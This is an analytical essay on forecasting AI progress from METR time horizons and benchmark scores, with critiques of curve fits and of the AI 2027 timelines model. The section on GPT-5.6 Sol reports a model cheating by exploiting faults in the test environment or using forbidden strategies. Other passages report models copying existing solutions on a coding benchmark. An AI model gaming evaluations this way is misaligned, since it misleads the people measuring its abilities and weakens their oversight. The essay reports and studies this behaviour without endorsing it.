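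The human times are uncertain too. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By Barry's calculation, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. The best-scoring of twenty growth curves is likely to owe some of its score to luck for the same reason.

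To correct for this, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is itself an extrapolation, and he could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

These corrections hardly affect the long-run trend, but they could remove a recent acceleration, because evidence of curvature depends on the newest points, which METR measures least well. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 138 days on average, or every 151 days with the noise correction. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later, the same correction changes the doubling time from 104 days to 166. This calculation leaves GPT-5 unchanged, since the correction made little difference to AI models before Opus 4.5.

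### A hyperbola with a singularity in November 2026

After the release of GPT-5, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong fitted METR's horizons with

H = C/(t₀ − t)^q

This is the 1960 population equation with different letters, and its scale effect is B = 1/q. The fitted horizon became infinite in November 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2, and on 15 November 2026 with q = 3. The last date is two days after the one von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated for world population. According to the post, these curves had much smaller squared errors than an exponential.

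Another member checked the code and found that its author had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then compared all the errors on the original scale. Fitting to logarithms treats a miss by a factor of two as equally bad for GPT-2 and GPT-5. On the original scale, only misses on the longest horizons count for much, so the exponential was bound to look bad. When the critic fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the q = 2 hyperbola's 0.209. The hyperbola also did worse when both were fitted to logarithms. The author accepted the correction and edited his post.

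His own results had already suggested an exponential, because the hyperbolic fit kept improving as he raised q, up to 40. The curve's growth rate is q/(t₀ − t), so if q and the time to the singularity are both large, the rate hardly changes over a few years. At q = 40, B is only 0.025. He had limited q to 3 or less by analogy with physics, and because he assumed that the singularity would come within a few months of AI models being able to do month-long tasks. The predicted date depended heavily on that limit. The dates for q = 1 and q = 2 have already passed.

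Kwa and colleagues had also found that an exponential fitted the data on AI models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. But the LessWrong critic noted that a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, looked almost identical to a plain exponential. An S-curve with an additional parameter had a slightly smaller error than either. The correction removed the evidence for an imminent singularity but did not establish that growth is exponential.

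### A ceiling that later AI models passed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses an S-curve to argue that growth may be about to level off. The curve, fitted to 15 frontier AI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has an inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which growth slows in absolute terms. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

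This comparison has the same flaw as the one on LessWrong. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. In squared minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about ten times as large as the error from doubling the figure for GPT-4. The S-curve can therefore be badly wrong about the early AI models, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth, and still have a very low error overall. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

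The logistic curve fitted by Ge and colleagues can be tested against later AI models. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in their fit is June 2025. Of the AI models closest to that date, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 had 109, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. In December 2025, two months before the date on the preprint, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. The lower end of that estimate's interval was 110 minutes, which is below the ceiling, so this one result did not refute the curve.

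Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with this curve. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's newer tasks. If other models' horizons rose similarly, the ceiling would be about five hours, less than half the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Using only private tasks or correcting for noisy human times still leaves that estimate above seven hours. Making both changes lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Growth may still level off, but above the ceiling this curve implied.

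Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which an AI system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. On this view, overlapping S-curves have produced what looks like steady exponential growth, and that growth will end unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

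They support this with a proof about a product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. In that product, the growth rate starts at k and drops by roughly one at each inflection, so growth only ever slows. The theorem therefore explains how growth might fade, but not why METR's doubling times became shorter after 2024. The fitted version can reproduce the shorter doubling times because its reasoning boost applies only to AI models trained to reason, so it switches on abruptly with o1-preview in September 2024.

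The two-component forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results for the strongest AI models shortly before then, so they cannot be used to test the predicted flattening. Both forecasts were already too low by February. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of 207 days gives a task length of less than four hours for February, or less than six with the adjustment for newer tasks.

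The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version of the paper in 2026 under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past. The paper's stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, which doesn't require this particular S-curve to be right.

METR says in its tracker that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second point is correct and is a reason to distrust any estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

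### Four paths with nearly the same score

In February 2026, Jonas Moss compared several curves in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitting them all in the same way. He used item response theory, a method developed for educational tests. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both from right and wrong answers.

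Moss treats the AI models as the students. The average difficulty of a task rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR's method has no separate measure of difficulty. Moss then models ability as a function of release date. If ability rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. If ability curves upward, the horizon grows superexponentially, and if ability levels off, so does the horizon.

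He fitted four paths to the results for the newer tasks. The table shows the mean dates on which each path reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
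| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates forecast for a one-month horizon look late, given that AI models had already reached 12 hours by February 2026. Moss's date is September 2028, and he estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months. Counting back at that rate gives a horizon in February 2026 of about one hour if his month is 167 working hours, or about five hours if it is 730 calendar hours. He probably used calendar hours. His fit ends with GPT-5.2, so it does not include the later Opus 4.6.

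The four held-out predictive scores differ by at most about six points, and Moss concludes that the data cannot distinguish between the paths. Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, because such scores mainly measure interpolation. Here, when the test leaves out one result, the fit still includes the same AI model's results on all the other tasks.

The three rising paths are also close together at first. Their mean dates span ten months for a one-month horizon, but two years and seven months for a 125-year horizon. The horizon keeps doubling about every 4.3 months on the linear path, while on the quadratic path it doubles every 2.4 months on average between those two thresholds.

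Moss also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. His estimate of the singularity's date was practically the same after fitting as in his prior, so a date forecast from these data reflects the forecaster's prior. The power law allows growth to be slower or faster than exponential. Its fit was superexponential, but this is weak evidence because the saturating path scored about as well.

### The reply from METR and the refit

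Kwa replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that Moss had used only the more recent part. He expected a straight line and a power law that curves only slightly upward to fit the whole period best. The objection was reasonable, because a curve that bends strongly upward through the AI models since 2023 should miss the earlier ones, so a longer record might have ruled it out.

Moss combined the old and new results and refitted all four curves. Their scores moved closer together, to within about three points. The early AI models had introduced a visible kink roughly where the newer data begin, and all four smooth curves fit badly there. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 looked better than a plain straight line, but he did not fit one to the longer record because of the computing time required. Without that comparison, the refit does not show whether growth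 changed speed once or keeps accelerating. For forecasting, he preferred to use only the newer data, which avoids the kink but leaves out the evidence about how often growth changes speed.

Moss argued that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold by considering only tasks of average difficulty for their length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a horizon of 21 minutes for an average task but less than one minute for a task picked at random, since hard tasks pull the success rate down. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that METR fits its curve to tasks of all difficulties, so its slope already reflects much of this variation. Moss agreed that he had misdescribed METR's method, but still thought the random-task figure required a separate calculation.

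The statistician's own Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's estimates were so low because they treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. Using a random task instead of an average one delays Moss's 80% dates by 10 to 20 months, depending on the path, but doesn't help researchers choose between the paths.

### Whether longer tasks are harder in proportion

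All these curves assume that multiplying task length by a given factor adds about the same difficulty anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They used item response theory and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

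The new curves had better average scores than the best of METR's versions on all 12 held-out measures. The gain came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Those models are at or near the start of the fits that begin in 2023 and 2024, so errors in their horizons can change the estimates of recent doubling times. Nguyen and Fithian also found that when an AI model attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve implies about 60% if attempts are independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

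They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. This supports a straight line for the past, but forecasting in hours also requires converting ability to task length, and nobody has measured that conversion beyond 30 hours. A horizon of 125 working years is more than 8,000 times as long as METR's longest task.

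A month-long project might require planning and memory that shorter tasks never test. Difficulty would then rise steeply with task length, and time horizons would grow more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same rate. Or an AI model that can handle a week's work might need few new skills to handle a year's. Difficulty would then level off, and time horizons would rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI with fully general abilities could technically have an infinite time horizon.

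*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, that time horizons can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite. It also warns that not all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. Moss's quadratic path, for example, has ever shorter doubling times but gives a finite horizon at every date. Evidence that METR's line bends upward would therefore not be evidence for a singularity.

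### Data that would separate the curves

The most useful addition would be longer tasks with measured human times. On Moss's mean dates, the quadratic path reaches one month in November 2027, when the linear path has reached only about a fifth of a month. METR's usual error is a factor of 2 in either direction, so a fivefold gap should be detectable, but only with tasks lasting hundreds of hours. These would be expensive, since having three people attempt each of thirty 300-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours, more than ten times the human working time behind the 2025 paper.

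METR would also need to check how hard the new tasks are for AI models, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the existing ones. Otherwise a bend in the line could come from the tasks instead of the models. Testing older and newer models on the same tasks would help, because errors that affect both would largely cancel out. Such testing becomes harder as companies withdraw old models. METR retested only 14 of 33 models for its January update.

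Forecasters could make better use of each new result by publishing their predictions before METR releases it. The frontier record has too few AI models for a demanding hindcast, and someone who chooses a curve after seeing the data can always find one that fits. Published predictions would also test explanations of the recent speed-up. If it came from a rapid but temporary increase in reinforcement learning, the doubling time should return to around seven months as that increase ends. If growth has settled on a faster exponential, the doubling time should stay near four months, and if growth is superexponential, the doubling time should keep falling.

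## When the measured quantity becomes a target

A falling doubling time would not prove that AI models were improving faster. When world population stopped following the 1960 curve, the equation was wrong but the population counts were still accurate. Benchmark scores, however, can stop tracking ability while still fitting a curve, because developers train for the test or AI models exploit its scoring. People usually mean this when they cite Goodhart's law. Forecasters can replace a wrong curve with a better one, but if the scores no longer track ability, any curve fitted to them will mislead, so forecasters need a different measurement.

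Suppose that a measured time horizon H equals the horizon A that a model's real ability would give it, multiplied by a distortion factor D:

H = A·D

A constant D, like a constant error in task lengths, leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if A doubles every 7 months and D starts to double every 14 months, H doubles every

1/(1/7 + 1/14) = 4.7 months

The chart would show growth speeding up by half, although ability was growing at the same rate as before. After 14 months the distortion would reach a factor of 2, which is no more than METR's usual error for a single model. Once D stopped growing, the measured doubling time would return to seven months, and the chart would show a false slowdown.

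### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

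| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is an order of magnitude above the lowest. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February. Compared with that result, the lowest figure implies no growth in four and a half months, the middle one implies a doubling about every eight weeks, and the highest implies a doubling every month.

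None of the three rules for handling cheating attempts recovers the true horizon. We can't tell from a cheating attempt whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may make the horizon too short, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

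The standard rule also works only for cheating that METR detects. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating that METR misses counts as success. If newer models cheat more and METR keeps catching the same share, missed cases will become more common and steepen the trend even under the standard rule.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible judgement about one model, but nobody can use Sol to test the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat,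 so the differences between the figures may reflect the test as well as the model.

### What the SWE-bench audits found

Training can distort a trend even if no model cheats during the test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects, and a model solves one when its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

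Experienced engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, they found faults serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Because the engineers chose problems that models failed, this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems still make up 16% of it. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to those scores could easily mistake the limit created by faulty problems for a limit on the models' ability.

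Exposure to the problems during training, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the 31 too, so the comparison does not prove that exposure caused the rise, but the rise is small enough that exposure could explain it.

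OpenAI competes on the benchmark it was judging, though the evidence against the benchmark includes OpenAI's own model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The problem extends beyond programming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, cites research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 57% of the time. This suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

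In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found many of the tasks to be broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

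If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. Some are too easy, because their tests let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Counting all of those as passes raises the maximum implied by the engineers' review to about 75%, still below 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose descriptions were misleading or left out what the tests required. They may have guessed well from the surrounding code or had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied existing solutions. Much of the rise from 23% to 80% may be due to better programming, but the scores alone don't show how much.

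### Fourteen tasks and the 2025 trend

METR keeps some of its tasks private but has published descriptions of their subjects. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that knowing the subjects is enough to make the measure easy to influence. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original set contained only 14 tasks in that range. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies were working on anyway. A company could buy or generate similar training tasks and lengthen its models' horizons without seeing METR's tasks, perhaps unintentionally. The post does not accuse any company of training for the chart.

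Training priorities can also shorten a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training for them for safety reasons. If a company later relaxed such a policy, its next model's horizon would jump, which would look like faster general progress on the chart.

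Small gains in success rate matter because they produce large increases in a model's time horizon. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calculates that each additional 6 percentage points in a model's overall success rate on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

The forum post's author also claimed that METR's logistic fit makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. He had recovered the trend using only each model's overall success rate and the distribution of task lengths. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied that he had replaced the logistic with a different curve and still found exponential growth. He attributed the growth to the data, in which task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and success rates rise at a roughly steady pace. The post's author accepted that the choice of curve hardly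 mattered, but still considered the overlap between METR's subjects and the companies' priorities a more serious risk, which refitting the same results cannot test for.

METR staff largely conceded this part of the criticism. One author of the original METR paper disputed some of the post's claims but put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his own list of reasons people overrate time horizons. In his note for METR, Kwa explained that better tasks are hard to make because companies can turn anything with automatic grading into training material. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on. He stood by the slope of the long-run trend.

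Targeted training, like errors in human task times, would hardly affect the long-run slope but could produce most of a recent acceleration. For example, if it had doubled the horizon of Opus 4.6, it would account for one of the 14 doublings since GPT-2 but more than half of the 1.75 doublings since GPT-5.

### Private tests and combined scores

To avoid testing models on tasks they saw in training, OpenAI has experts write new tasks privately, as in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work graded by trained reviewers. OpenAI admits that this approach takes far more resources. Private tasks keep the answers out of training data, but companies can still train on similar work, and models can still exploit the scoring. Secrecy also makes faults harder for outsiders to find.

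Another defence is to combine many benchmarks, so that gaming any one of them has little effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and estimates them all together from

expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and adds results from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of companies reporting only their best scores. If each of 39 equally weighted benchmarks had its own unrelated distortion, averaging would reduce the typical error about sixfold. It would do nothing about a distortion that all of them shared. Epoch acknowledges that companies can optimise for certain benchmarks and that the index may then overestimate some models.

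*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the statistical method behind the index, tests for this by comparing models' capabilities as estimated from benchmarks that companies had optimised for with those estimated from other benchmarks. The difference averaged 0.12 units, which the paper describes as small. This is good evidence against heavy gaming of a few famous tests. But the comparison relies on the researchers knowing which benchmarks companies had targeted, and it would show little difference if companies were training for both groups. An average over all models also cannot show whether the distortion has been growing, which is what matters for a trend.

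The ECI and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but the essay on the missing y-axis suggests that changes in the test problems could explain both results, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. New benchmarks after 2023 concentrated on mathematics, coding and reasoning just as companies released models trained to reason, and they separated stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and its trend steepens at about the point where models move from one group to the other. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster after that point. This could happen without any gaming if test designers choose problems on which current models differ. The essay calls its evidence on the ECI far from conclusive.

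### Whether higher scores go with wider ability

If companies were mostly training for individual tests, a model's rank on one benchmark would be a poor predictor of its rank on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests. Release dates inflate Epoch's figure, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. The correlations are still evidence that gains are broad.

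Benchmark scores do not explain why the gains are broad. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. This could reflect one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or companies may be improving many unrelated abilities separately because customers want them all. The paper finds slight evidence for separate improvement in a weaker, borderline-significant pattern, in which Claude models tend to do well on tasks that require using software and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. If the abilities are improving separately, the trend can continue only while companies keep paying for each improvement, so a forecaster would need to extrapolate their spending as well as the scores.

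Benchmarks can also agree with one another without predicting performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models' scores on commonsense benchmarks with their performance on eight tasks that require unstated social, physical or temporal knowledge. The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only a narrow subset of these tasks. Reworked versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order and predicted performance no better.

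METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checks this more directly for programming. Four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had adopted, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for disagreement among maintainers. About half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests would still not have been good enough to merge. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so this isn't a firm limit on their ability.

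The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, a statistically clear gap. The evidence about the trend is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The benchmark therefore overstated how much usable code the models wrote, but it may have been roughly accurate about how fast they were improving. Such checks also go out of date quickly. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more of their code.

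## Forecasts that add an acceleration the data do not settle

Better tests can make the record of AI progress more trustworthy, but forecasters still have to decide how it will continue. The best-known attempt is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It explains the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*, a scenario published alongside it in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The model starts from METR's time horizons and adds two accelerations that don't come from a fit to METR's data: each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the last, and AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

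### From a 15-minute horizon to a date

The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, on average 30 times as fast. The company could run 30 copies of it per human research engineer using 5% of its computing power.

The forecast starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025, a compromise between METR's seven months since 2019 and the shorter doubling times in more recent data. Jurkovic's median for the horizon a superhuman coder needs was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks might be much easier than real work of the same length.

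Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% probability, superexponential growth 45%, and growth slower than exponential 10%. In his superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The group's later model calls this ratio the doubling difficulty growth factor and applies it to the amount of AI progress that a doubling requires, rather than directly to calendar time. If the first doubling takes T months and the ratio is d, then n doublings take

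T·(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months. With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, the total is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the system faster and cheaper.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | d = 1 (exponential) | d = 0.9 | d = 1.1 |
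|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.3 | September 2028 | July 2027 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 | February 2039 |
| 1,200 working years | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 | August 2055 |
| Infinite | – | never | December 2028 | never |

The d = 0.9 path is a form of hyperbolic growth. The growth rate rises by a ninth each time the horizon doubles, which corresponds to a scale effect of about B = 0.15. Raising the required horizon from ten years to 1,200 delays the forecast date by only four months on this path, compared with two years and seven months on the exponential path.

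Changing d from 0.85 to 0.95 moves the date at which the horizon becomes infinite from September 2027 to September 2032. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that the group's newer model is highly sensitive to d and that there is little data on it. Changing d can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### The argument from an unlimited horizon

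The main theoretical reason for choosing d below 1 is the AI Futures Project's argument that if an AI system will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time". A physicist commenting on the group's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and preferred an exponential as the choice that assumes least. That objection is weaker for time horizons than for population or output, because a time horizon can become infinite without any physical quantity doing so.

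A better objection appears in a footnote to the original forecast. METR scores AI models on whether they complete a task, not on whether they do better than people. Skilled people also fail more often as tasks get longer, and their horizon on METR's tasks is only about 90 minutes. An AI system could therefore beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic thought horizons might still become extremely long, but they were unsure how much they could infer from this about the range they were forecasting.

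Even if the horizon does become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reached a year and then speed up sharply, or it could have begun speeding up in 2025. Both paths lead to an infinite horizon, but at very different dates.

Lifland and Jurkovic also had a more direct reason to expect acceleration. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They acknowledged that this might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also cited the faster doubling since 2024, but a one-time increase in the growth rate would explain that equally well.

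### titotal's critique and the revisions

After studying the forecast's code, the blogger titotal (June 2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve was arbitrary, that assumptions were driving the results, and that the fit to METR's historical data was weak.

Changing the starting point shows how much the assumptions matter. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 times shorter, a ten-year horizon would arrive 27 months later on the exponential path but less than four months later on the d = 0.9 path. The d = 0.9 forecast therefore depends little on the model's measured ability.

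Running the d = 0.9 curve backward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 56 minutes dates GPT-2's two-second horizon to April 2017, almost two years before OpenAI released it. A constant 4.5-month doubling time dates it to February 2021, two years after the release. METR's 207-day doubling time comes within a month of the real date, though METR fitted it to these same models. The forecasters could reasonably argue that old models are a poor guide to new training methods, but then the old models cannot support a value for d either.

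The authors defended their model as the "least bad" available and said that publishing it let others examine and improve their reasoning. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good record on existing data before anyone based decisions on it. People who have to plan now need some forecast, and the authors expressed their uncertainty more honestly with wide intervals than they would have with a single date. But METR's plain exponential was also available, and it relied on fewer unsupported assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, mentions a simpler remedy, which is to set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, as its author had already done when running the simulation.

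Lifland revised the model in response to feedback, which made its median dates about two years later. titotal thought most of his objections still applied. In December 2025 the group replaced the model and added a disclaimer to the old one that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

| Version | Whose forecast | Milestone | Median |
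|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon model, April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2027 |
| Horizon model, May 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2029 |
| New model, December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Update, early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI that a company would value so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this milestone more than a year earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their reasons included METR's new task set and results for newly tested models. The new tasks had shortened the estimated recent doubling time, so part of the revision came from a change in how the models were measured.

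### How the predictions have done so far

Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's 2025 predictions and estimated that progress on the quantitative ones was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Later results were closer to the predictions. METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Going from 15 minutes to three hours takes 14 months on the d = 0.9 path and 16 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. The result supports the forecasting model's recent growth rate but is almost no evidence for d, because the two-month gap between the two paths is much smaller than the error in METR's measurement.

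Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), notes that the scenario itself put the 80% horizon at about 11 hours by July 2026. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into horizons using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. This gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. By this estimate, the scenario's date was about two months too early, but the converted horizons are themselves extrapolations.

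Naam then compares them with OpenAI's data on its own research work. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the July results were much the same. The scenario's figure is 44 times longer.

This is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate how much research a company can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled. Researchers tend to give better models harder work, which can keep the success rate flat while ability rises. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. He also reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters still describe *AI 2027* as roughly the future they expect.

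### A multiplier for AI's help with research

The model's second acceleration comes from AI speeding up its own development. The model measures the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate, then assumes the rate rises along the way. In the model's example, AI speeds up progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87 times, but an error in the code made it 3.06.

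Suppose the distance is 48 months of progress and the multiplier applies to all of it. That progress takes 25 months under the intended formula and 19 under the faulty one. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that the mistake had moved their median by about nine months. Comparing the forecast with past horizons would not have revealed the mistake, because the multiplier affects only the future.

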